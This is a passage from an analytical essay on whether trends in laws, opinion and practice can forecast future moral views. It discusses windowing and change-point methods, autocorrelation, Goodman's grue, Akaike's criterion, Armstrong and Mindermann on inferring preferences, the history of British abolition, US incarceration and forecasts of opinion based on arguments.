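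But the formula assumes that one straight line fits the whole window. If the causes of the older changes no longer operate, adding older years makes the estimate more precise but less relevant. The courts and legislatures that kept imprisonment near 110 for decades did not keep it there after 1972, and more data from the 1930s could not have corrected for that. For the same reason, data from the thirteenth century may not help predict moral opinion in 2100 unless the forces that shaped opinion then are still at work. Judging which causes have lasted requires historical evidence, because the length of a series doesn't show whether they have.

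One compromise is to keep all the data but give older years less weight. The designer picks a half-life, the age at which a year's weight falls to half that of the latest year. For example, the imprisonment rate changed by an average of about +0.3 a year before 1972, +11.8 from 1972 to 2007 and −9.1 after 2007. If the change within each period is treated as steady, a half-life of ten years gives a weighted average fall of about 2.6 a year and a projected rate of about 290 in 2050. A half-life of twenty years gives an average rise of about 1 a year and a projected rate of about 390. The average changes from a fall to a rise at a half-life of about sixteen years.

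Discounting older evidence therefore avoids a sharp cutoff, but a designer still has to choose the half-life. Nobody has a moral reason to prefer a half-life of fifteen years to one of seventeen. The designer could pick the one that would have given the best forecasts in the past, but would have to decide which forecasts to score and how far ahead they should look. The half-life that works best for forecasting one year ahead may be far too short for forecasting the year 2100.

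Change-point detection estimates the edges of the window from the data. The simplest version tests each possible break date, fits a separate line on each side, and keeps the date that gives the smallest total squared error. The learner then extrapolates only from the years after the latest break. This is better than a fixed window when a trend has clearly changed, as the trend in imprisonment did in the 1970s.

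For the years since the peak, a single line from 2007 to 2023 leaves a total squared error of about 5,100, while separate lines for 2007 to 2019 and 2020 to 2023 leave only about 430. The second line slopes slightly upward, so the forecast for 2050 is about 395 instead of 70. However, that line rests on four observations, and the break marks the pandemic. If the designer requires at least ten years between breaks, the method can't use this one and the forecast stays at 70.

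Adding a break never makes the fit worse, so the designer must also set a penalty for each one. A low penalty produces many short periods and a high one produces a few long periods. Changes in record-keeping can also create false breaks. The new counting rule of 1977 alone added about 7,000 prisoners to the recorded total.

It is also hard to tell when a new trend has begun. From 1972 to 1979, the imprisonment rate rose every year but stayed below its old record of 137, set in 1939. Someone watching in 1976 could reasonably have thought that the rate was returning to normal after the low years around 1970, much as Blumstein and Cohen's theory implied. A method sensitive enough to detect a new trend by then would probably also have given several false alarms. The small increases of 2022 and 2023 are hard to interpret for the same reason.

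### Neighbouring years

Long yearly series are less precise than they look, because neighbouring years are not independent evidence. Mueller and Kluckow report that about 1,210,300 people were serving prison sentences of more than a year at the end of 2023, and that prisons admitted 472,300 people during the year. Even if everyone admitted was still in prison at the end of the year, the other 738,000 prisoners, or 61 per cent of the total, must have been carried over from 2022 and so counted in both years. A single decision to impose a long sentence in 1990 could add one person to the total every year until 2010.

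Moral language changes slowly too. Wheeler and colleagues smoothed each word's frequency by averaging it with the three years before and the three years after, so neighbouring values share six of their seven years. Even values four years apart, beyond the reach of the smoothing, were strongly correlated, at 0.70 for authority words and 0.90 for both group words and general moral words. Wheeler and colleagues warn that the smoothing makes significance tests on their fitted curves suspect.

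A common correction shows how much this can matter. If the correlation between neighbouring observations is *r* and fades at a constant rate with distance, *n* observations tell us about as much about the average as

*n* × (1 − *r*) ÷ (1 + *r*)

independent ones. For authority words, a correlation of 0.70 over four years implies about 0.91 over one year. The 108 yearly values are then worth about five independent observations. This is only a rough figure, since part of the correlation comes from the long-term movement that a learner is trying to detect, but it is a long way from 108.

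Blumstein and Cohen's forty-one steady years likewise provided far fewer than forty-one separate tests of their theory. Switching ProgressGym from centuries to years would raise the number of dates from nine to about eight hundred and show swings that the century models hide. But the observations would not be independent, and a learner that treated them as independent would greatly underestimate the uncertainty in any slope it found.

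## Why past fit cannot choose between rival patterns

Even if every yearly figure were independent, a learner would still have to decide which pattern the figures belong to. Goodman explained this difficulty, which he called the new riddle of induction, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

### Green emeralds and grue ones

In the eighteenth century, David Hume pointed out that logic can't guarantee the future will resemble the past. He thought people expect this out of habit, because they have often seen one kind of event follow another. Goodman noticed that people form such habits about some regularities and not others, and asked what distinguishes the two kinds.

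Choose a date, such as 1 January 2036. A thing is grue if someone observes it before that date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green, so every one of them is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the grue hypothesis implies that any emerald first dug up after the date will be blue. Finding another thousand green emeralds before 2036 wouldn't help, because they would all be grue as well. (No emerald has to change colour for this. One found today is green and will stay green.)

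Goodman called a predicate projectible if past cases give reason to extend it to new ones. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is some reason to expect that the next piece will, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to expect that the man beside him is too. "All copper conducts electricity" and "all men in this room are third sons" have the same logical form, so we can't tell from logic alone which one past cases support.

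Grue seems like a trick to most people at first, because its definition joins two colours and a date. Goodman answered with a partner word, "bleen", which swaps the colours. People who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if observed before 2036 and bleen otherwise", so our word would seem like the trick to them. The philosopher Richard Swinburne had a better objection, which is that we can check whether a stone is green without knowing the date, but to check whether it is grue we must know when it was first observed. Where the two conflict, he would expect the property that needs no date to continue. This seems a good enough reason to set grue aside, but it helps much less in choosing between moral rules.

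### Three rules that fit the same history

A moral version of grue might say that concern extends to every sentient being whose treatment people debate before 2036, but only to humans after that. (A sentient being is one that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences.) Nobody believes this, and Swinburne's test would throw it out. These rules are harder to dismiss:

- **Rule A:** moral concern extends to all sentient beings.
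- **Rule B:** it extends to those able to press their claims, for example through petitions, strikes, lawsuits or revolts.
- **Rule C:** it extends to those whose exclusion no longer pays the people who exclude them.

None of the three rules mentions a date, so all pass Swinburne's test. The table shows whom each rule would eventually include. An asterisk marks a past case where the rule's fit is disputed.

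| Group | A: sentient | B: able to press claims | C: exclusion no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people | included | included* | included* |
| Women | included | included | included* |
| Same-sex couples | included | included | included* |
| Hens | included | excluded | excluded while cages save money |
| Prisoners | included | partly included | depends on what prisons cost and save |
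| Possible digital minds | included if sentient | included if they can argue their case, sentient or not | excluded while using them as tools pays |

Enslaved people rebelled, escaped and published accounts of their lives, but most had no vote and little access to the courts, so whether rule B covers them depends on what counts as pressing a claim. Rule C is open to dispute in all three past cases. Historians still argue over whether colonial slavery was profitable when the British Parliament abolished it. Men benefited from the unpaid housework of women who depended on them, and arguably kept much of that benefit after women won the vote. Excluding same-sex couples never brought anyone much money, so it is hard to say when it stopped paying, unless "pays" also covers votes and social approval.

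Suppose the designer settles these disputes in the rules' favour, so that each rule predicts all three past cases. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence *E*, then gives

P(A | *E*) ÷ P(B | *E*) = [P(*E* | A) ÷ P(*E* | B)] × [P(A) ÷ P(B)].

The term in the first brackets compares how strongly the two rules predicted the evidence. If both rules made the evidence certain, that term is 1, and a designer who began by thinking A twice as likely as B will still think so. Fit with the past therefore doesn't help the designer choose between the rules, even though the learner should plan for hens without cages under A and need not under B.

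A designer can also revise a rule that gets a past case wrong. Rule B fails to cover infants, who have legal protection but can't ask for it. Counting claims that other people make on a group's behalf would fix this, but B would then also cover hens, since animal charities campaign for them. The narrow and broad versions of B give the same answers about women and same-sex couples but different answers about keeping hens in cages.

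### How the moral rules differ from grue

As with emeralds, more cases of the same kind don't help the learner choose between A and B. If the learner's records also included the extension of the vote to working men, that case would support both patterns, because working men are sentient and could press their claims.

Rules B and C are more plausible than the grue hypothesis. Goodman made up grue to raise a puzzle, and nobody expects blue emeralds, whereas a historian or an economist might defend either rule. It would be a mistake to treat them as logical curiosities, or to favour A just because its rivals appear in an argument derived from grue.

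Grue and green also agree on every case before the chosen date, whereas the moral rules already disagree about groups alive today. The countertrends may fit B and C better than A. Suppose A gives a probability of 0.3 that people would still keep most hens in cages today, and B gives 0.9. The fact that most hens are still caged then triples the odds of B relative to A. Defenders of A can reply that concern for animals takes longer to develop, and raise their figure to 0.9, so that the hens no longer count against A. But a rule that allows so much delay gives no firm forecast for 2100 unless its defenders say how long the delay should last.

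Imprisonment is harder to interpret. Rule B fits the fact that most American prisoners, who can't vote, have had little influence on how long the country imprisons people. Rule C fits if voters thought that locking more people up saved them more in crime than it cost in taxes. Rule A fits a fivefold rise in imprisonment poorly, though a society can care about prisoners' suffering and still imprison many people. Not all the recent changes favour B and C. Californians voted against cages for hens even though hens had no part in the decision, which is a problem for B in its narrow form.

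Rules A and B may be answers to different questions. People might come to see that all sentient beings matter but act on it only where the victims can resist. Rule B would then be the better forecast of the law, and Rule A the better statement of what the law should be. Anyone can settle the emerald question by digging one up after 2036 and looking at it, but waiting until 2100 to look at the law would show only which rule forecast it better.

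Since the shared cases can't choose between the rules, philosophers and statisticians have looked for some other way to break such ties.

### Entrenched words

Goodman's solution was entrenchment. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another word for the same things, to make predictions. Green has a long record of such use and grue has none, so where they conflict we should project green. He allowed new words to inherit some entrenchment from older, related ones, so his rule still lets scientists coin terms.

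In morality, entrenchment favours words already in use, which may carry the errors that a trend-following learner is meant to escape. In Archimedes' Syracuse, people confidently used the well-entrenched words "citizen", "slave" and "barbarian" to predict who was fit to govern or to serve. A learner that preferred such words would have spread concern more evenly among citizens before it considered anyone else. In modern English, "citizen" and "person" have a longer record in law and politics than "sentient being", which puts rule A at a disadvantage. "Poultry" is also well entrenched, and it groups hens by their use to people.

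A defender of entrenchment could say that a word's long survival is evidence in its favour, since people give up words that keep leading them to false predictions. This is fairly convincing for colours and metals. If emeralds started turning up blue, people would soon stop projecting green. The argument is weaker for moral words. In Syracuse, every correct forecast that slavery would last entrenched the word "slave" further without making slavery any more acceptable. Entrenchment may therefore help to forecast the next few decades, when people will probably think in much the same terms, but it is a poor guide to which of those terms are mistaken.

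### Natural properties

The American philosopher David Lewis offered a reason to prefer green to grue that doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary. He held that some properties, which he called natural, mark real similarities between things, while others group things that have little in common. Having an electric charge is a natural property, but being grue is not, because a green stone found this year and a blue one found in 2040 are both grue and yet differ in colour. A learner that followed Lewis would extend the patterns that use more natural properties.

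Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, applied this idea to moral words. They were answering a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, in which people on a distant planet use "right" and "wrong" to guide and criticise conduct, as we do, but apply the words according to a different moral theory. If a word refers to whatever governs its use, our "wrong" and theirs refer to different properties, and we would be talking past each other. Yet most people feel that we would really disagree. Lewis's idea explains how we could. If one moral property is much more natural than its neighbours, it acts as a magnet for reference, so both planets' words refer to it, and anyone whose use of the word doesn't match that property is mistaken.

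If "matters morally" has always referred to sentience in this way, then a slaveholder and an abolitionist in 1800 were talking about the same property, and the slaveholder was wrong about it. Rule A would state the truth about that property. This result is attractive to anyone who wants to call past exclusions errors and not merely old customs.

The designer would still have to establish that sentience is the most natural candidate. It seems more natural than profitability, which varies with prices and technology. But a social scientist studying why laws change might find that power and cost explain more. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, discusses two groups whose moral words pick out different properties. Williamson argues that the properties need not be equally natural, only natural enough for each group's attitudes to pick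 them out, and that the groups may keep disagreeing about whose distinction is better. The response compares the groups to two communities of inquirers who treat different predicates as basic. Their position is close to that of people who speak of green and people who speak of grue.

Willard Van Orman Quine, who also used natural kinds to address the riddle, asked why human judgments of similarity should match the world. He suggested that natural selection was responsible, since creatures whose sense of similarity led to good predictions would have left more offspring. This may explain why people can sort berries reliably, but it doesn't similarly support their sense of which beings are morally alike, because an ancestor who cared equally about every sentient creature would probably have left fewer descendants than one who favoured relatives.

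A learner could not predict what people will value in 2100 even from a complete list of natural properties. Even if "wrong" has always referred to needless suffering, people could go on misjudging what is wrong for another century. A designer might ignore the forecast and aim at the property itself, but the learner would then rely on a theory of ethics rather than a trend.

### A pattern that people can learn

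The fact that children learn morality might suggest that it has one definite pattern. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) make an argument of this kind in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They start from how new facts change our judgments. We may think it was wrong to break a promise, then right when we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. People learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new actions. They argue that nobody could learn to do this if right actions had nothing in common that could be described without moral words.

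They argue against a form of moral particularism, the view, associated with the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, that general principles can't capture morality. This form holds that morality is "shapeless", meaning that the actions a moral word correctly applies to share no pattern in non-moral terms. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends a limited form of this view. Part of the case against shapelessness is that words apply to things because of how those things are, so a difference in whether "right" applies should reflect a difference in the actions. Tsu concludes that this argument gives no compelling reason to expect a shared pattern and that shapeless particularism remains viable.

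Philosophers often support shapelessness by pointing out that people can extend evaluative words to cases that no non-evaluative description seems to cover. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that more general factors, not specific to evaluation, can explain this. If he is right, the difficulty of defining "cruel" in non-evaluative terms is only weak evidence that cruelty has no pattern.

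If morality is shapeless, then A, B and C are all false as exact rules, and any extrapolation a trend-following learner makes from laws, prices and head counts will eventually go wrong, however well it fits the past. Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that there is a pattern, their argument doesn't show which one it is.

One rule that fits all three judgments in their example is that people may break a promise if doing so saves more lives than it takes. Another is that they may break it if doing so prevents more harm of any kind than it causes. The rules give different answers when breaking a promise would save a hundred people from broken legs. A child who learned only from those three judgments could have picked up either rule.

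Saul Kripke raised the same problem about arithmetic. He invented an operation called "quus", which gives the same answers as addition unless one of the numbers is 57 or more, in which case the answer is always 5. Someone who has only added smaller numbers has behaved just as they would have if they were following quus. People nevertheless agree about the next sum, presumably because they share a tendency to go on in the same way. They share such a tendency in morals too, but it would reflect the time they lived in. Children in Syracuse learned from their parents to apply "just" to new cases in a way that allowed slavery.

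### Simplicity as a statistical score

Picking the simplest of the rival patterns, as most people probably would, is difficult because simplicity has several meanings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*, a theory may count as simpler because it involves fewer entities, causes or processes, has fewer adjustable parameters or extraneous assumptions, or explains the data in a more unified way. Rule A imposes the fewest conditions, since it mentions only one property of a being. Rule C is arguably more unified, because it explains moral change with the same self-interest that economists use to explain prices. Rule B needs no assumptions about which animals or machines are conscious.

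Statisticians have made one of these meanings precise. A curve with many adjustable numbers can bend to follow the noise in the data, so it will fit past observations better than it fits new ones. The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how large this effect is on average. His criterion scores a model by

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters and *L* is the probability (strictly, the likelihood) of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower score is better, so each extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to pay for itself.

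*How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (Forster and Sober, 1994) brought this result to philosophers. Forster and Sober argued that the data themselves can support a choice between forms of curve, because we can use them to estimate how accurately each form will predict. The traditional view was that data can't determine a curve's form, so prior beliefs, simplicity or a background theory must settle it. On Forster and Sober's account, simplicity is valuable because it helps prediction, and we need not assume that the world is simple.

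With few observations, the basic penalty is too mild. The usual correction adds 2*k*(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* − *k* − 1), where *n* is the number of observations. Suppose a designer has nine scores for one moral question, one for each of ProgressGym's centuries, and assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. The size of the noise then counts as one of the *k* parameters.

| Pattern | *k* | Basic penalty, 2*k* | Small-sample correction | Total |
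|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant level | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Straight line | 3 | 6 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| Curve with a changing slope | 4 | 8 | 10 | 18 |

To beat the constant level, the curve must raise ln *L* by more than 6, making the nine scores over 400 times as probable. Without the correction, a factor of about 7.4 would be enough. A straight line must cut the sum of squared errors by about 41 per cent to beat the constant, and the curve must then cut the remaining sum by 55 per cent to beat the line. These demanding standards give a designer a sound reason to distrust a high extrapolation order when there are only nine centuries of data.

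The criterion estimates how well a model will predict new data, assuming the data come from the same source as the old. A forecaster of moral change can't take that assumption for granted. For the nine centuries, new data from the same source would be a second set of scores from the same period, perhaps from a different sample of books, rather than a score for the following century.

For American imprisonment from 2007 to 2023, the corrected criterion gives a single straight line a score of about 105 and two lines with a break in 2020 a score of about 75 (lower is better), even after a penalty for the break date. The calculation overstates the difference because it treats neighbouring years as independent, but the broken line is still clearly better by this measure. A designer who followed the criterion would therefore accept the broken line's much higher forecast for 2050. However, the score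 reflects only how well each model would match new readings from the same seventeen years, so it cannot show whether the slight rise after the pandemic will last until 2050.

The criterion's penalty for adjustable parameters also cannot separate rules A, B and C, because none of them has any. Rules that fit the past equally well therefore get the same score. If they differ, as they do over hens, the rule that fits better scores better, whether or not it is simpler.

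In *Model Selection*, the philosopher John Norton accepts that Akaike's criterion is useful for finding a true relation that random error has obscured, but he denies that it supports a universal principle in favour of simple theories. Forster and Sober had connected the criterion with the choice between Copernicus's astronomy and Ptolemy's, but noise in the measurements was not essential to that dispute. Norton thinks that scientists who appeal to simplicity are really relying on background facts about their subject. Physicists have good reason to expect a straight line for a spring under a light load because they know how springs behave. For moral change, the corresponding facts would be about what moves people to include or exclude a group, and anyone who knew those facts could appeal to them instead of to simplicity.

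### Separating values from mistakes

A learner that infers values from conduct must also separate what people want from their mistakes and weaknesses. It would be natural to choose the simplest explanation of what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this doesn't work. (Occam's razor is the traditional name for the preference for simple explanations.)

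Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function, *R*, represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and weakness. The observer knows only the behaviour, *π*, and looks for a pair that satisfies *p*(*R*) = *π*. They assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help.

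For any reward function whatever, some planner produces the observed behaviour. Take a shopper who always buys the cheapest eggs. Among the explanations that fit perfectly are these:

- The shopper wants nothing at all and buys out of fixed habit.
- The shopper wants to do exactly what they do, so every purchase is a success.
- The shopper wants the opposite of everything they do and always picks the worst option available.

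Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation. Any complete explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three contain hardly anything else, so they are close to the shortest possible. A realistic account, in which the shopper cares a little about hens but avoids thinking about farms, is probably longer because it would have to include many odd details of human bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account is longer, but they offer this as a conjecture.

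Their result about reversed values matters more for a trend. For any pair (*p*, *R*) that fits, there is a reversed planner, −*p*, which does with any set of wants what *p* would do with the opposite set. The pair (−*p*, −*R*) produces exactly the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer, since it adds little more than two minus signs. A century of new laws against cruelty to animals shows growing concern for animals if legislators are fairly good at getting what they want, but a growing wish to hurt animals if legislators reliably defeat their own purposes. The second reading is absurd, but neither the laws nor a preference for short programs rules it out.

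A wrong guess can lead to a result far short of the best one. Whatever policy the machine adopts, some reward function fits everything the person does and makes the machine's shortfall at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

One limit of the argument is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, but admit that nobody has a settled account of what makes a language reasonable. Goodman's grue and bleen raise a similar difficulty. The result also concerns only behaviour. A scientist who understood how the brain reaches decisions could perhaps reject the idea that shoppers aim at the opposite of what they buy, but would first have to decide which brain processes count as wanting something and which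 count as getting it wrong.

People often infer one another's wishes correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They say people could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. The assumptions are not the same everywhere. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about risky choices was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would allow a machine to infer the rest.

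Rules A and C could each rest on a different assumption of this kind. A supporter of A might say that people in 1800 already valued relieving suffering but failed to see that this ruled out slavery. A supporter of C might say that slaveholders pursued profit competently, and that societies gave up slavery when it stopped serving them. Both accounts fit the same laws. To choose between them, a designer might assume that a change that follows new information corrects an error, while a change that follows a fall in profits leaves people's values unchanged. Parliament's reasons for its 1833 vote would then matter a great deal.

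## Testing the rivals by their causes and on later history

Parliament's reasons for ending slavery matter to a forecaster too, because the cause of a trend can show when the trend is likely to stop. Suppose the water in a bath has risen steadily for ten minutes. The readings fit equally well with a forecast that the water will rise until it spills and a forecast that it will stop at the overflow pipe. Someone who knows about the pipe can choose between these forecasts without waiting.

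Rules A, B and C suggest different causes. Under A, people widen their concern because they come to see that excluded beings suffer, so the trend should eventually reach hens. Under B, excluded groups force the change, so it should stop at the first group that can't organise. Under C, practices end because they stop being profitable, so cages should last as long as they save money. All three rules may predict that Parliament would end slavery, but they differ on what should have happened just before. Historians can check, for example, whether slave owners were losing money.

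### Did slavery stop paying?

The historian Eric Williams made the best-known case for something like rule C in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery helped pay for Britain's industrial growth, and that British capitalists turned against slavery once the sugar colonies declined and their protected market stood in the way of free trade.

Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977), whose title describes abolition as economic suicide. He argued that the colonies were thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and declined afterwards. Kaufmann and Pape draw on his work in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999). British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. Kaufmann and Pape regard Williams's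 account of decline as discredited. Some later historians have revived part of it by pointing to a glut of sugar just before the ban, but a few bad years are much weaker evidence for rule C than an industry in lasting decline would be.

Kaufmann and Pape also estimated that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade between 1808 and 1867 cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of national income a year, and that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mainly from disease. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

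This estimate depends on Drescher's evidence, against Williams, that the colonies would have prospered without abolition. Naval, legal and diplomatic costs came to 0.05 per cent of national income a year, and compensation to slave owners to 0.09 per cent. The rest is business, customs revenue or cheap sugar that Britain gave up. The largest items are the slave trade itself, at 0.55 per cent, and exports to the British West Indies, at 0.54 per cent. (The items add up to 1.95 per cent, but the printed total is 1.78.) If the colonies would have declined anyway, as Williams thought, Britain would have lost much of this even without abolition.

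The naval patrols are a cleaner test, because Britain got no direct economic benefit from them. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that the patrols used more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak. The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but they reduced the trade only modestly until Brazil, under British pressure, passed its own ban in 1850. Opponents tried several times to end the patrols. Gwee and Tan analysed the votes and found that ideology best explained who wanted to keep them.

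The best evidence on the other side comes from slave revolts. Ablan (2024) argues that revolts destroyed property, disrupted exports and raised security costs, which cut the value of slaves and made owners more willing to give them up for compensation. Members of Parliament whose constituents owned slaves in rebellious colonies were more likely to support abolition, and Ablan estimates that this explains 37 to 43 votes. Falling profits seem to have mattered, but they fell because enslaved people rebelled, which is what we would expect under rule B. The finding supports both B and C, so it doesn't help a designer choose between them.

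A revolt could also set abolition back. Blackburn's *Gunboat Abolitionism* describes how fear of revolutionary ideas and a huge slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, blocked reform in Britain for a time. The victory at Trafalgar then removed the threat of invasion. By 1807 British politicians also knew that the US Congress would probably end slave imports the following year, and they didn't want the Americans to get the moral credit.

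Abolition is still not a simple victory for rule A. Lecky counted the British campaign "among the three or four perfectly virtuous acts" of nations, and the historian David Brion Davis thought he was basically right, according to Howard Temperley's review on The Victorian Web. Kaufmann and Pape argue instead that the Protestant Dissenters at the core of the movement cared less about foreigners than about rooting out corruption in English society, and that they won at several points because a mainstream party needed their support. Sympathy for the enslaved was not enough by itself. *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Asterisk's interview with the historian Christopher Brown, discusses the many people who learned about the slave trade, were horrified and did nothing.

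Rule C in its simple form fits this history badly, since Britain gave up a trade that was still profitable. A designer can make it fit by saying that abolition paid the slave owners, who received £20 million, and that only taxpayers lost. But the rule then allows almost any exclusion to end, provided somebody is willing to buy out the people who profit from it. This history suggests that voters might ban hen cages while cages still save money. It doesn't show that they will, because the campaign against slavery depended on a religious movement and a balance of parties that may have no counterpart in the debate over cages.

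### Why slaughter and imprisonment rose

The economic causes of the rise in slaughter are fairly well understood. People generally eat more meat as they get richer, and average income worldwide has roughly tripled since 1961. Breeders and farmers also made chicken much cheaper to produce, which shifted much of the new demand to chickens, the smallest farm animal in common use.

This explanation suggests when the rise should slow. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s, and meat consumption tends to level off in the richest countries. The United States kills about 27 chickens a year per resident, including those for export. At that rate, a world of ten billion people would kill about 270 billion a year, so a forecast far above that would have to assume some further cause. The total could also fall sharply if a substitute became cheaper than chicken.

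Crime explains only part of the rise in American imprisonment. Crime rose steeply from the 1960s and fell from the early 1990s, but the imprisonment rate kept climbing until 2007. In *The Growth of Incarceration in the United States* (2014), a committee of the US National Research Council attributed the growth in state imprisonment between 1980 and 2010 almost entirely to policy. Courts sent more people to prison for each arrest and prisoners served longer, and the two changes contributed about equally. Politicians passed mandatory minimum sentences and other harsh laws when voters feared crime and race shaped much of the debate.

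On this account, imprisonment should stop rising when legislators change the laws or run short of money, so a learner would do better to watch sentencing bills than to extend the most recent trend. The account also weakens the case for treating the prison data as evidence about hens, because a law passed in response to fear of crime is weak evidence that people accept confinement in general.

The committee's findings also count against one version of rule C. It concluded that making long sentences even longer deters little crime, so the extra years of prison probably weren't worth their cost. Voters may have believed that they were. A learner using rule C would then need to forecast people's beliefs about costs as well as the costs themselves.

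### Security and its loss

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell propose a cause that could produce both an expanding moral circle and its reversals. They argue that human morality is flexible and responds to signs of danger. People who face disease, violence and competition for scarce goods tend to develop moral attitudes that favour their own group and to treat outsiders as threats, but their sympathies can widen when life is secure. Buchanan and Powell describe inclusive morality as a luxury good, which societies can lose if conditions become harsh again or if a demagogue persuades people that conditions have worsened.

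British abolition fits this account, since reform stalled during the panic over revolution and succeeded after Trafalgar. American prisons filled when people feared crime, which also fits. The account may also explain why measures of people's attitudes towards animals point in the opposite direction from measures of their conduct, although this is an inference rather than Buchanan and Powell's claim. Rising wealth lets people buy more chicken, but it also makes them more secure, which may increase their concern for animals.

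A learner that accepted this theory couldn't project a single trend to 2100. It would have to predict that concern will widen if people remain secure and shrink if they don't, and then forecast wars, epidemics and harvests. The theory is also hard to refute unless somebody measures the threat separately. If an apparently safe society turns against outsiders, a defender can always say that people felt threatened.

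### Arguments that spread

Pontus Strimling of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm and his colleagues have a more precise theory. They claim that the arguments for an opinion determine whether it will spread. Their 2019 study compared a mathematical model's predictions with more than forty years of American polls on moral questions. The study covered 74 issues, according to Stockholm University's press release, *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. Opinions that people defended as fair or as preventing harm gained support, and the stronger that connection was, the faster they gained it. Support for gay rights grew quickly because the arguments against them rested mostly on authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia changed more slowly because both sides had strong arguments about harm or fairness.

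The theory assumes that almost everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, but only conservatives also respond to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals therefore drift towards the opinion with the better arguments of the first kind. Conservatives are equally open to both sides, so they follow whichever opinion they hear defended more often. If *l* and *c* are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the favoured opinion, the conservative share rises at each step by

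*d* × *s* × *q* × (*l* − *c*),

where *d* is the chance of hearing an argument, *s* the chance of being persuaded by it and *q* the proportion of liberals. The growth among conservatives stops only when they catch up with the liberals, who keep moving until nearly everyone agrees.

Experiments on individuals have given the first assumption mixed support. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine issues and found that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty were generally more persuasive, especially among liberals.

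To turn the theory into forecasts, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, used a measure they call argument advantage. Participants see a moral question and a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". They tick the ones that support their own answer and the ones they think their opponents would use. The score is the average difference between the two sides on the widely accepted kinds of argument, and it runs from −1 to 1. If a share *y* of the public holds an opinion in year *T*, the forecast for a later date, *τ* time steps ahead, is

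ln[*y*ₜ₊τ ÷ (1 − *y*ₜ₊τ)] = ln[*y*ₜ ÷ (1 − *y*ₜ)] + (*α* + *β* × argument advantage) × *τ*,

with *t* standing for the starting year. The researchers estimate *α* and *β* from past trends across many issues. Suppose the term in the last round brackets is 0.1. An opinion that half the public holds would reach about 60 per cent after four steps and 92 per cent after 24. It could never pass 100 per cent, unlike a straight line.

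They tried the method in a held-out test, fitting it to data up to a certain date and scoring it on later data. They forecast public opinion on 63 issues in the 2018 General Social Survey (GSS), a large American survey that usually runs every two years. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, which is the square root of the published mean squared error.

| Data up to | Repeat the last value | Continue the past trend | Use argument advantage |
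|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 2012 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 2014 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 2016 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Past trends did help predict the future, and the arguments improved the predictions somewhat when the forecast covered at least four years. But the researchers measured argument advantage with surveys taken years after 2010, so the scores may partly reflect what had happened by then. For example, the success of the gay rights movement could have made people quicker to see the issue as one of fairness. One reason to doubt this is that people who agreed with an opinion gave it nearly the same score as people who disagreed.

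Strimling and colleagues also forecast 102 opinions up to 2030 before the next survey data came out, which removes this problem. Some of these forecasts may already be failing. Because the acceptance of same-sex relations has a large argument advantage, the theory implies it should have risen after 2018. In the GSS, the share of Americans who see nothing wrong with such relations fell from 57 per cent in 2018 to 55 per cent in 2024. The researchers expect single events to disturb opinion temporarily, so they can still hope for a recovery by 2030.

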